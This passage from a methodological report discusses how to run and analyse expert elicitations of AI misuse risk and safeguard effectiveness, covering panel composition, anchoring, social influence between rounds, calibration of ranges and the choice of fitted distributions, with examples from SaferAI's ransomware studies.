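Superforecasters don't fill any row of the coverage table, since organisers choose them for their general accuracy. That is partly an advantage. Halstead and Righetti note that the biases of their convenience sample of experts do not affect the superforecasters, whose tournament records are unrelated to their opinions on AI. Superforecasters also rarely have a commercial stake, and they are used to questions about human intentions, on which few specialists are reliable. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues studied,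 they forecast the result more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts.

Superforecasters probably rely more than specialists on the briefing the organisers write. If 13 of them have read the same 16-page briefing, they are not 13 independent sources on elite exploits. Organisers should therefore report superforecasters' answers separately from the specialists', as the worm and biorisk studies did. SaferAI instead had superforecasters lead the experts' discussion.

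### What to publish about the panel

A reader who wants to judge a panel needs to know:

- how many people of each kind the organisers invited, and how many accepted and finished each round
- which parameters each expert was qualified to estimate
- who employs or funds the experts, and what the study paid them
- whether any of them wrote the study, commented on drafts or worked on the safeguard
- each expert's answers, without a name but with a label for the type of expertise and interest

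The organisers can list the panellists' names separately from the answers, so that employees can disagree with their employers in private. If the organisers label each answer with the panellist's type of employer and only one panellist works for a developer, that label would identify her, so they should use a broader one.

The AI studies fall short of this list. None of the three names its experts when describing its panel, so readers cannot check whether any of them were also authors. This matters most for SaferAI's paper, because 12 of its 20 authors work elsewhere, including two at Cisco, which sells security products, though one of the 12 was still at SaferAI when he did the work. In the worm study, Halstead and Righetti at least reported their own estimates separately from the experts'. But the experts who had commented on drafts may have seen estimates that the researchers deliberately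 left out of the briefing.

The studies also have people in common. Luca Righetti co-wrote both the worm study and the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study, and the institute helped to run the worm survey. Murray and colleagues thank Halstead for advice, and Halstead and Righetti thank Omer Nevo, a co-author of SaferAI's paper. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it makes agreement between the studies weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

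## Running the rounds and limiting anchoring

Organisers need to collect the panel's estimates without suggesting answers. People tend to give estimates close to a number they have just seen, even if the number has little relevance to the question, which psychologists call anchoring. Organisers can't remove every anchor, because experts need some numbers, such as past attack rates, to answer well. But they can decide which numbers experts see and when, and keep records that would show how much those numbers affected the estimates.

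### How a panel works through a question

Classic Delphi limits social pressure by keeping the experts apart, so they see only an anonymous summary of each other's answers. The IDEA protocol adds a conversation between the private estimates. A panel estimating a bypass probability would go through these steps:

1. The organisers send a briefing that defines the safeguard, the attackers and "usable help", and summarises the evidence.
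2. Each expert writes down an estimate, a range and reasons before seeing anyone else's.
3. The organisers show everyone all the estimates and reasons, without names.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion of why the answers differ.
5. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, which can be the same as the first.
6. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The group doesn't have to agree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the discussion as a way to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. For example, an expert who assumed that "attackers" includes state agencies should change her estimate when she learns that the question excludes them. Saeri and colleagues similarly wanted the feedback in their Delphi study of 24 AI risks to remove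 disagreements that came only from misunderstood definitions, while protecting experts from pressure to conform or defer to status.

A live discussion gives up some of that protection, because anyone who defends an estimate aloud reveals whose it is. To limit this, the facilitator can read out the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates and ask the whole group to argue for each in turn. The facilitator's wording can also anchor the experts. "Why is this one so low?" suggests that the estimate should go up, so a more neutral question is "What would have to be true for this to be right?"

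### SaferAI's ransomware panel

SaferAI followed this procedure in its December 2025 cyber study, with nine experts and two rounds. The experts worked on one model, in which experienced criminals attack small companies with ransomware. They made their estimates in their own time and met between rounds for an online workshop, where superforecasters questioned their reasoning. They had also received forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, because many specialists have little practice with probabilities.

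The researchers described the AI's capability by the hardest benchmark task it could solve, because a phrase like "a model somewhat better than today's" would have meant something different to each expert. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. A typical question was how likely a criminal group with full access to the model would be to complete a step of the attack if a particular task was the hardest the model could solve. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten on that task and on all easier ones. They also asked experts to infer what else such a model could do, rather than consider only the skills the task required.

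With this design, a modeller doesn't have to reconvene the panel when a developer releases a new model. They can find the hardest task the model solves and look up the corresponding estimates. But the experts had to judge what success on an exercise implies about a real attack, and nobody has measured that relationship.

In each round, each expert estimated the ransomware model's ten factors at five levels of capability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert therefore gave 200 numbers per round and 400 over both rounds.

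To limit the number of questions, Murray and colleagues did not ask about the effect of AI on any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without it. The omission matters little for a single step, because AI could raise the chance of success by a factor of at most 1.18, from 85% to 100%. But if AI raised three such steps from 85% to 100%, the attack's overall chance of success would rise by a factor of 1.63, and the model would show no change. A safeguard model that used the same shortcut would miss the benefit of blocking that help.

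### The pilot of March 2025

Nine months earlier, a SaferAI team had tested the approach on a single step, in which a cybercrime group creates malware for an attack on a large American company. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left after the first hour. The researchers excluded two of the remaining seven for misinterpreting the question, which left five people with usable estimates for every task.

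The experts worked in two separate groups, and the organisers put experts from the same organisation in different groups. The organisers told everyone that the criminals had a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The experts then considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read about it and give a first estimate, five to see and discuss their group's answers, and two and a half to revise.

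As in SaferAI's later models, the experts assumed that the criminals had access to the AI's capabilities, so they did not estimate the bypass probability. The same procedure could elicit that probability, with red-team results replacing benchmark tasks as evidence.

Murray and colleagues published the estimates from both rounds of this study, whereas many studies publish only the final ones. The table gives the first and second estimates, in percent, of the five experts who finished.

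| Expert and group | 7-minute task | 42-minute task | 123-minute task | 244-minute task | 330-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, group A | 30 → 28 | 55 → 45 | 40 → 40 | 55 → 60 | 65 → 70 |
| 3, group A | 35 → 28 | 35 → 35 | 30 → 32 | 40 → 55 | 70 → 70 |
| 4, group A | 27 → 28 | 42 → 45 | 50 → 45 | 60 → 60 | 75 → 75 |
| 5, group B | 25 → 25.5 | 27 → 27 | 30 → 30 | 35 → 33 | 37 → 38 |
| 7, group B | 25.5 → 25.5 | 30 → 28 | 30 → 30 | 32 → 33 | 38 → 38 |

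Five people can't establish how experts in general behave, but their answers do show traces of several anchors.

### The baseline as an anchor

Two experts in group B answered 25.5% for the easiest task, and another expert in that group initially answered 25.1% for the next one. These answers are so close to the 25% the experts had been given that they must have started from that figure and added a little, rather than thinking about malware from scratch.

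That was reasonable, since the question was about how much AI would change the probability, but it means that the estimates depend on a number the panel did not produce. Suppose the true baseline is 15%. The pilot can't show whether an expert who answered 38% would have kept that answer if she had been given the true baseline, or lowered it in proportion, to about 23%. If AI helps only with this step, her original answer implies an uplift of 1.5, and a safeguard with a bypass probability of 0.2 would remove 27% of the risk. The reduction would still be 27% if she had scaled her answer. If she had kept the 38%, the uplift would rise to 2.5 and the reduction to 48%.

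Organisers can check whether the official baseline anchors experts by asking for their own baseline before showing them the official one. They can also show half the panel a lower published estimate and the other half a higher one, telling both halves that other estimates exist. If the halves then give similar uplifts, the choice of baseline matters little when estimating the safeguard's relative effect.

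In the December study, Murray and colleagues found that one expert had estimated a factor with AI assistance at a third of its value without AI, apparently because he or she had ignored the baseline. Organisers can catch slips like this by checking answers before the discussion.

### The organisers' own figures

Experts who review a finished model see the organisers' answer to every question. SaferAI had one specialist review each of its baseline models, and Murray and colleagues worry that this drew the reviewers' estimates towards the figures already in the models. As an alternative, they suggest having several experts build models independently and then reconcile them, which would cost much more.

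SaferAI's test with falsified probabilities doesn't rule out anchoring, even though the reviewer disputed every one. For example, he proposed 60% in place of a false 85%. He may have believed 60% regardless of the false figure, or he may have believed the original value of 50% and been pulled up 10 points. A second reviewer who saw the original 50% would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If that reviewer had also said 60%, the false figure probably had little effect.

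Halstead and Righetti avoided this anchor by leaving their own estimates out of the worm survey's briefing. But the respondents still read the researchers' arguments about elite exploits, which could shift their answers as much as seeing a number could.

Withholding the organisers' estimates can also deprive respondents of useful information, since the organisers may have spent months on the subject and a respondent has only a few hours. A good compromise is to collect first estimates without showing the organisers' figures, then add those figures to the feedback as one more anonymous entry. The organisers should write down their own estimates before they see the panel's, because the panel's answers can anchor them too, as may have happened in the worm study.

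### The expert's previous answer

Some participants in the pilot told the organisers that they felt biased towards raising their estimate each time, because each task was harder than the last. The final answers in the table fit this description, rising in 17 of the 20 steps from one task to the next, falling in two and staying level in one.

However, an unbiased expert would also give rising answers, because a model that can solve a harder task can by assumption solve the easier ones too, so it should be at least as useful to a criminal. A study that presents the tasks to everyone in the same order can't separate this correct pattern from the drift. The two falls both came at the 123-minute task, which expert 1 thought more tedious than creative. Expert 1 wrote that solving it would not show that a model could handle other, more useful tasks, which amounts to rejecting the ranking.

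The December study probably did not solve this problem. Its experts received all the task descriptions at once, which Murray and colleagues suspect also encouraged steadily rising estimates. One expert instead gave the same estimate for every task associated with a factor.

A better test is to start half the panel with the hardest task. If those experts put it at 50% and the experts who reach it last put it at 65%, the order probably caused much of the difference, if the two halves are otherwise similar. With only five experts, chance differences between the halves would hide all but a very large effect. Organisers with a bigger panel can give each expert only one task, which removes the drift but takes 25 people to get five answers for each of five tasks.

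The order of questions matters even more when experts compare two safeguards. Suppose an expert believes attackers would get past a basic filter 30% of the time and a stricter one 5% of the time. She gives 30% for the basic filter, then starts from that figure when she considers the stricter one and stops adjusting at 15%. The stricter filter appears to let through half as many attackers, when she believes it lets through a sixth as many. If half the experts judge the stricter filter first, the organisers can compare the two groups' first answers, which have no earlier answer to anchor them.

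Experts also see their own first answer when they revise it. In 10 of the pilot's 29 pairs of estimates, including those of the two experts who left early, the second estimate was the same as the first. The experts who kept their answers may have been confident, or they may not have managed to rethink the question in two and a half minutes. Asking experts to write one reason why their first answer might be too high and one why it might be too low would at least make them reconsider it.

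### How far experts move towards the group

The influence that experts have on each other is easier to measure. Take an expert's first estimate, her second estimate and the group's first-round median. The share of the distance to the median that she moves is

Share = (log second − log first) / (log median − log first)

If an expert revises her estimate from 0.01 to 0.03 and the group's median is 0.1, she has moved log 3 / log 10, or 0.48, of the distance to the median on a logarithmic scale. A share of 0 means that she did not move, and 1 means that she adopted the median. On a linear scale, her share would be only 0.22. Logarithms suit small probabilities because tripling a small probability is a large change.

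All the estimates in the pilot lie between 25% and 75%, so percentage points work well enough. The measure is erratic for experts who start close to the median. For example, expert 4 moved from 42% to 45% when the group's median was 41%, which gives a share of −3. It therefore makes sense to count only estimates that began at least 5 points from the median of the expert's own group. Of these ten estimates, three did not move, four moved part of the way to the median, and three reached or passed it. Their median share is about 0.6.

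The largest revision came from an expert in group B who left early. This expert first gave 75% for the easiest task, while the other two members gave about 25%, and then lowered the estimate to 30%. Murray and colleagues report that some participants interpreted the early tasks differently from the rest, so the expert probably misread the task and the discussion corrected the mistake. The worm survey had no discussion followed by a revision, so its respondents would have had less chance to notice a similar mistake. In a panel of four experts, one such mistake can shift the median a long way.

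The share of the distance that experts move towards the others' estimates overstates social influence, because a hurried first estimate contains some random error. An expert who thinks again will on average end up a little closer to the others even if she hasn't seen their answers. To correct for this, organisers need some experts to answer twice without feedback. If those experts move 0.2 of the distance and the experts who get feedback move 0.5, the feedback accounts for about 0.3.

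### Two groups that settled on different answers

In the pilot's final answers, group A put the criminals' chance of success with the most capable model at 70% to 75%, and both remaining members of group B put it at 38%.

The groups had adopted different arguments. Members of group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solved such difficult tasks would help them greatly. Members of group B thought that competition exercises are isolated puzzles, while developing real malware involves many connected problems, and that few people can use AI well for it. Expert 5 wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on difficulty and more on "is this challenge representative of a real network environment".

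Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but not between the groups. On the 244-minute task, the spread of answers in group A fell from 20 points to 5, and the two members of group B ended up in exact agreement, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If SaferAI had run only group B, the agreement would have looked like strong evidence that AI gives criminals modest help.

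The discussions did not create the whole difference. Group A's members already gave higher first answers on the second task, when the groups had held only one discussion, so the split may have put the optimists about AI's usefulness together by chance. The difference is still a useful warning, because both groups had the same materials and instructions. Organisers who split a panel could let the groups exchange their reasons before the final estimate. Expert 5's comment suggests that at least some participants would have taken the other group's argument seriously.

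### Experiments on social influence

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether this kind of influence helps. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate facts such as Switzerland's population density five times in a row. Some students saw other people's answers between attempts and some did not. Those who did gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but their average became no more accurate.

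*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that an online group's average answer became more accurate over the rounds when each member saw the answers of the same small number of other people. This happened because people with poor first answers tended to revise more than people with good ones.

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they answer 90, 110 and 220, which average 140. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the average stays at 140. But if the first two move only a tenth of the way and the third moves six-tenths, the answers become 95, 113 and 172, and the average improves to about 127.

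In other groups, Becker and colleagues showed everybody one person's answer. Those groups moved towards that answer, so their accuracy depended on whether it was right. This resembles a panel in which a famous virologist speaks first.

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that the final answers of Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate individuals' answers in most of the studies they compared. Murray and colleagues cite a finding by Hanea and colleagues that discussion improved accuracy in the IDEA protocol.

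These results are compatible, because feedback improves the average only if the people who are most wrong are also the most willing to change their estimates. That is plausible for population densities, since people often know when they are guessing, but less certain for AI misuse. An expert who has never learned the outcome of a forecast about AI-assisted attacks may keep her estimate because she is stubborn or because her job requires confidence. The favourable experiments justify a discussion round, but they don't show that an AI panel's second estimates are better than its first.

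### Telling learning from conformity

Organisers should ask for a reason with every revised estimate, because an expert who has learned something can usually say what it was. "I hadn't realised that the classifier also screens the model's answers" is a good reason to lower a bypass probability, while "I was higher than everyone else" isn't evidence about the classifier. The pilot's published table has only one column for reasons, and expert 7 left it blank for all five tasks, so readers can't tell why that expert changed the estimates.

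The direction of the changes can also help show whether experts learned something or merely conformed. If they merely conform, the high estimates fall, the low ones rise and the median hardly moves. If they learn an important fact that most of them lacked, the whole group can shift in one direction, even beyond its original range. On the 244-minute task, group A's median rose from 55% to 60%, but only because experts 1 and 3 moved towards expert 4, who had started at 60% and stayed there. Expert 4 may have had the best argument or been the most forceful speaker.

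The organisers could get a clearer answer by running an experiment within the elicitation, randomly assigning some experts to see only the group's numbers and others to see only the reasons. If the experts who see only numbers revise their estimates just as much, the reasons probably aren't what persuades experts. Most AI panels have too few people for this, but a study the size of Saeri and colleagues' could do it.

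Organisers can also include a few questions whose answers they will soon know. For example, they could ask a bypass panel to estimate the result of a finished but unpublished red-team exercise. If the second estimates are closer to the result than the first, and the experts who changed their estimates least were the most accurate to begin with, feedback is probably working as it did in Becker and colleagues' successful groups. A few such questions can't prove that the estimates of rare catastrophes also improved.

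Organisers can take several simple precautions without first diagnosing the cause. They can keep entries in a shared spreadsheet hidden until everyone has finished, and invite the most senior person to speak last. They can also show all the anonymous estimates instead of only the median, so that experts see how much they disagree.

Most importantly, the people running the elicitation should publish the first-round estimates along with the second. Suppose five experts initially put a safeguard's bypass probability at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and after the discussion each moves halfway to the median of 0.2. With an uplift of 5, the median estimate of the risk reduction is 64% in both rounds, but the range of individual estimates narrows from 32–76% to 48–70%. The narrower range is an improvement if the discussion produced new evidence. But if it only made the experts more comfortable with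 each other's answers, the wider range describes what they know more accurately, and a developer who sees only the second round will be too confident in the safeguard.

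## Eliciting ranges and reading their width

A panel's estimates of a parameter can span a wide range for two reasons: each expert may be very unsure, or confident experts may disagree. Suppose three experts estimate s1, the probability that an attack succeeds with AI help:

| Expert | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.002 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.02 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

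Each expert's range spans a factor of 4, but the panel's answers run from 0.0005 to 0.2, a factor of 400. The three ranges don't overlap, so at least two of them must miss the true value. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value and the experts' errors were independent, two or more would miss only about 3% of the time. The ranges are therefore probably too narrow for the 90% confidence the experts claimed, an error psychologists call overprecision. Researchers usually need to know the true value to detect overprecision, but here the disagreement is enough, provided that all three experts understood the question in the same way. Agreement among experts doesn't show that their ranges are wide enough.

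If a modeller gives the three experts equal weight, their disagreement accounts for about 95% of the variance in the logarithm of s1. Widening each expert's range a little would barely change the result, so the organisers should find out why A and C differ by a factor of 100. If all three had instead given a best guess of 0.01 and a range of 0.0005 to 0.2, the panel's answers would span the same factor of 400, but the experts would have no disagreement to resolve and would need new evidence to narrow their ranges.

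### The four-step question

In a three-point question, the organisers ask for a best guess and two bounds that should contain the true value with a probability they set, say 80%. In the four-step question, which SaferAI's ransomware panel answered, the expert chooses the bounds and states her own confidence in them. The usual order is the lowest and highest plausible values, then her best guess, then her confidence.

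*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments that support this design. People were less overprecise when they considered the two bounds separately, and when they rated their confidence in a range instead of producing a range for a set confidence level. In another experiment, people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. This suggests people don't adjust their ranges enough when the required confidence changes.

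Organisers ask for the bounds first so that experts don't anchor on their best guess. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 550 members of the public, half of whom gave their best estimate first. The order did not significantly affect the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or how often they contained the true value. Best estimates were slightly more accurate when the bounds came first.

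Incoherent answers were a bigger problem. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the answer sets were incomplete or contradictory; for example, some gave a best estimate below the lowest plausible value. In the third, which included reminders about the order of the values, the share fell to about a ninth. Specialists may make fewer such errors.

### Converting ranges to the same confidence level

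An expert who is 60% sure of her range and one who is 95% sure have not given comparable answers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, solved this by stretching or shrinking each range in proportion to the stated confidence. If L is the lowest value, B the best guess, U the highest value, C the stated confidence and S the confidence the organisers want, then

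New lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

New upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess for a bypass probability is 0.05, and she is 60% sure that the true value lies between 0.02 and 0.10. To convert this to a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from her best guess to each bound by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower bound becomes 0.05 − 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.005 and the upper bound becomes 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.125.

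If her lowest value had been 0.01, the new lower bound would be 0.05 − 0.04 × 1.5 = −0.01, which is impossible for a probability. Hemming and colleagues set such bounds to zero. That is adequate for a chart, but a bypass probability of zero means the safeguard is perfect, which the expert never suggested.

Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale works better because the bounds can approach zero but never reach it. For probabilities, the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), is better still because it also keeps the upper bound below 1. The table converts the range of 0.01 to 0.10 in four ways.

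| Method | Lower 90% bound | Upper 90% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scale, each side × 1.5 | −0.010 | 0.125 |
| Logarithms, each side × 1.5 | 0.0045 | 0.141 |
| Log-odds, each side × 1.5 | 0.0044 | 0.139 |
| Log-odds, normal curve, each side × 1.95 | 0.0021 | 0.185 |

The last row corrects another problem with proportional stretching. On a normal curve, a 90% range is almost twice as wide as a 60% range because the extra probability comes from the thin tails. Proportional stretching would make it only one and a half times as wide.

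The choice of method hardly affects the relative risk reduction in this example. With an uplift of 5, the estimated reduction is 70% to 80% in the first row (with the lower bound cut off at zero) and 65% to 80% in the last. The choice matters more for a parameter like s1, because the harm from AI-assisted attacks is proportional to it, and the highest estimate is almost 50% higher in the last row than in the first. Whichever method organisers use, they should show each expert the converted range and let her change it, as Hemming and colleagues did between rounds.

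### How often the ranges contain the truth

An expert's hit rate is the share of her ranges that contain the true value. If she is well calibrated, about 80% of her 80% ranges will contain it. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step question in three small studies, where epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists predicted disease rates or marine invertebrate numbers. Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to predict outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish on one reef, and later compared 13 of the answers with monitoring data. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, analysed a panel's answers to three-point questions for a Japanese geological disposal programme.

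| People and questions | Claimed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Health experts and ecologists, four-step (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues) | 80% | 68% |
| Members of the public, four-step (Mandel and colleagues) | 80% | 62% to 67% |
| Reef participants, four-step, before discussion (Hemming and colleagues) | 80% | 69% |
| Reef groups' averaged ranges, after discussion (Hemming and colleagues) | 80% | 77% |
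| The two best of 21 geological disposal experts, three-point (Dharmarathne and colleagues) | 90% | 88% and 75% |

The four-step question therefore doesn't eliminate overprecision, though Speirs-Bridge and colleagues concluded that it probably reduces it. In the two of their studies that compared the formats, it improved on the three-point question by 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The experiments by Mandel and colleagues can't show whether the four-step question is better because every participant used it.

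People may give less overconfident ranges if they make a series of choices instead of stating the values directly. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computerised tool that works out a range from such choices. In four experiments, its ranges were much less overconfident than those from eight formats that required direct estimates.

In the reef study, the groups' improvement from 69% to 77% is one more correct range out of 13. The average width stayed the same, so the improvement did not come from giving wider ranges. But the study had no control group that revised its answers without a discussion, and averaging the ranges of all 58 people who finished gave a hit rate of only 69%. Park and Budescu also found that combining several people's ranges can reduce overconfidence. Choosing better individuals in advance is harder, because neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted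 accuracy in the reef study.

A modeller could use these results to widen an AI panel's ranges. If 80% ranges contain the truth only 68% of the time and the errors follow a normal curve, each side needs to be about 1.29 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, "within a factor of 10" would become "within a factor of 19". Ranges for AI misuse probably need at least this much widening, because the people who estimated disease rates and starfish numbers were predicting things that others had measured many times before.

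### How far apart the AI panels' answers are

The table collects spreads from studies of AI misuse. The last column divides the top of each range by the bottom.

| Estimate | Whose answers | Range | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 (Parry and colleagues) | Middle half of 77 people | 0.005% to 1% | 200 |
| The same | Middle half of the 15 who best predicted a laboratory trial | 0.01% to 0.725% | 73 |
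| Novices' success with AI if the trial is repeated in 2026 | Middle half of respondents | 6% to 7.5% | 1.25 |
| The same, if it is repeated in 2030 | Middle half of respondents | 8% to 15% | 1.9 |
| Criminals' chance of creating malware with the most capable AI (SaferAI's pilot) | All five experts' final answers | 38% to 75% | 2 |
| Yearly deaths from AI-enabled bioterrorism (Righetti) | One researcher's 90% range | 1,200 to 305,000 | 254 |

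The factors of 200 and 254 measure different things. The factor of 200 is the disagreement between people across the middle half of the panel, while the factor of 254 is Righetti's own uncertainty from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If Righetti's distribution is roughly lognormal, its middle half spans only a factor of about 10.

Parry and colleagues found that respondents agreed closely about the repeated trial but very little about the outbreak. They agreed about the trial partly because they already knew that 5.2% of novices with AI had succeeded in the first one. When 65 of the 77 respondents answered again three months after the first survey, they had seen each other's forecasts, and their estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together. This convergence could reflect learning or conformity, as in any second round.

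Most of the 200-fold spread lies below the median of 0.3%. The median is 60 times the lowest value, 0.005%, while the highest value, 1%, is only about 3 times the median. Disagreement above the median matters more for expected deaths. A respondent who moved from 0.005% to 0.05% would raise the average of 77 answers by less than 0.001 percentage points.

In SaferAI's ransomware study, the experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues found that disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task the AI could solve, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The experts may have been less sure about more capable AI. But probabilities also have less room to spread. Two experts who put an attacker's chance of success at 50% and 90% differ by a factor of only 1.8, although the odds they imply, 1 to 1 and 9 to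 1, differ by a factor of 9. Variance also depends on the size of the estimates. If every expert doubles her damage estimate for a harder task, the variance quadruples even though the ratios between the estimates haven't changed. Comparing quantities on a log scale and probabilities on a log-odds scale would help separate these explanations.

### Why distance from the group doesn't measure accuracy

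Murray and colleagues looked for overconfidence by comparing the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of her best guesses from the group's mean. They argue that an expert who knows she is an outlier should be less certain. For each expert, they calculated a rank correlation between width and distance, which would be 1 if her ranges always widened as her best guesses got further from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

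The measure assumes that all the experts have the same information. Suppose eight experts put a bypass probability at about 0.05, and a ninth, who has just tested the safeguard, puts it at 0.4 with a narrow range. If the truth is 0.38, only the ninth expert is right, but her answer lowers her correlation. An expert who gives narrow ranges near the group's mean and wide ranges elsewhere gets a high correlation even if the group is always wrong. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not test calibration against the truth.

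The correlation can also be high simply because width and distance are both absolute differences, which tend to be larger when the numbers are larger. An expert will usually give a wider range and be further from the mean when she estimates damage in the millions of dollars than when she estimates damage in the thousands, even if she chose her bounds carelessly.

### Testing calibration with known answers

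A proper test requires calibration questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. The experts give ranges without looking up the answers, and the organisers count how many ranges contain the correct answer. Dharmarathne and colleagues report that elicitations realistically include between 10 and 30 such questions, and show that this is too few to certify that an expert is well calibrated.

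Suppose the organisers ask for 90% ranges on ten questions and pass anyone with at least eight hits. A perfectly calibrated expert passes 93% of the time, but an expert whose true hit rate is 70% still passes 38% of the time. One whose true hit rate is 40% passes only about 1% of the time, so a short test can identify very overprecise experts. Requiring a hit rate of exactly 90% would reject more perfectly calibrated experts as the test gets longer. Such an expert gets exactly nine of ten questions right 39% of the time, but exactly 90 of a hundred only 13% of the time.

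Dharmarathne and colleagues propose a stricter test, which treats an expert as badly calibrated until the evidence shows that her true hit rate is within 5 percentage points of the rate she claimed. The test needs about 80 questions before it identifies good experts more often than exact matching does. The best geological disposal expert did not pass, with 14 hits out of 16.

Testing a whole panel is more practical. If nine experts each answer ten questions, they provide 90 ranges, which is enough to reveal a large average error. These ranges carry less information than 90 independent ones, because one surprising answer can fall outside every expert's range. Organisers can also use the results to give better-calibrated experts more weight.

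The survey by Parry and colleagues appears to be the closest an AI misuse panel has come to such a test. They scored respondents on 12 questions with known outcomes, using a rule that rewards forecasts that are both accurate and informative. But they used the scores to pick the best 15 forecasters, not to report how often the panel's ranges contained the truth. The questions also concerned a laboratory trial, so even a good hit rate would not have shown that the same people's ranges for outbreaks were wide enough.

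Asking a safeguards panel about finished red-team exercises would test the experts' ranges for the bypass probability, but not their ranges for the number of attackers or the harm those attackers do.

### How the fitted curve sets the tails

A simulation needs a complete probability distribution, which the four-step answers don't define. Hemming and colleagues point out that the format doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode (the most likely value), or how the remaining probability divides between the values below and above the range. The modeller fills these gaps by choosing a curve.

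Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the mode, citing research that experts tend to report the mode. They fit a beta curve, which covers values from 0 to 1, to each probability, and a PERT curve to each quantity. The PERT curve is a form of the beta with a minimum a, a maximum b and a mode m, and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. Another common choice for quantities is the lognormal curve, which has no maximum.

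Suppose an expert's best guess for H, the average number of deaths per successful attack, is 10,000, and her 90% range is 1,000 to 100,000. All three curves in the table have a 95th percentile of about 100,000.

| Curve | 5th percentile | Mean | Chance that H is above 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT from 0 to 200,000, best guess as mode | 3,800 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Lognormal, best guess as mode | 5,100 | 34,000 | about 1 in 70,000 |
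| Lognormal, best guess as median | 1,000 | 26,600 | about 1 in 2,000 |

The means differ by a factor of 1.5, but all are well above the best guess. Using them in place of the toy model's 10,000 would raise the deaths the safeguard prevents from 640 a year to between 1,700 and 2,560, without changing the relative risk reduction. The curves differ most in the far tail, where the PERT curve has zero probability above an average of 200,000 deaths, although the expert never said a higher average was impossible.

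Only the last curve matches the expert's lower bound. A PERT curve that excludes negative values can't match it, because the curve's 95th percentile is at most about 44 times its 5th. For a beta curve, the limit is about 58 if the mode is above zero. These limits matter little for a step that succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time. For a parameter like s1, which an expert might know only to within a factor of 10 either way, a normal curve on the log-odds scale is a better choice.

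Hemming and colleagues found that the choice between beta, PERT and lognormal curves made little difference to the charts they showed participants or to the discussions that followed. The choice can matter much more when a modeller calculates expected harm, which may depend mainly on the upper tail. In SaferAI's ransomware model, for example, the human experts' mean total risk was above the 75th percentile of their distribution.

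In two of SaferAI's nine models, risk was lower with current AI than without it. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to the ranges that Claude gave when simulating the experts. These were often narrower and more symmetric than the skewed baseline ranges, which lowered the means. For example, a PERT distribution from 0 to 200 with a mode of 10 has a mean of 40. If an estimator raises the mode by a fifth, to 12, but narrows the range to 5 to 20, the mean falls to about 12 and the modelled risk falls by about 70%.

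Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme outcomes separately instead of relying on experts to allow for them in their ranges. Organisers could add a question such as "What is the chance that the average is above 1 million deaths?" and choose a curve that matches the answer. But small probabilities are hard to judge, as the answers for the highest damage bin in the worm survey showed.

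## Eliciting how the parameters depend on each other

An expert's range for a parameter describes her uncertainty about that parameter alone. A modeller who samples each parameter separately in a simulation assumes that the parameters are unrelated, which is often wrong.

Suppose an AI company runs two filters, and an attacker gets past each with probability 0.1. If the filters are independent, the attacker gets past both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If half of the attackers who get past the first filter also get past the second, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With the toy model's other values, AI help adds 80 expected deaths a year when the company runs only one filter. Adding the second filter prevents 72 of those deaths in the independent case but only 40 in the other. Testing each filter separately can't distinguish the two cases.

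Dependence also affects how uncertain the final result is. Suppose a model multiplies four lognormal parameters, each with a 90% range that extends a factor of 10 either side of its median. The product's 90% range extends a factor of 100 either side if the parameters are independent, and 10,000 if they are perfectly correlated. If the logarithms of every pair have a correlation of ρ, the factor is 10 to the power √(4 + 12ρ).

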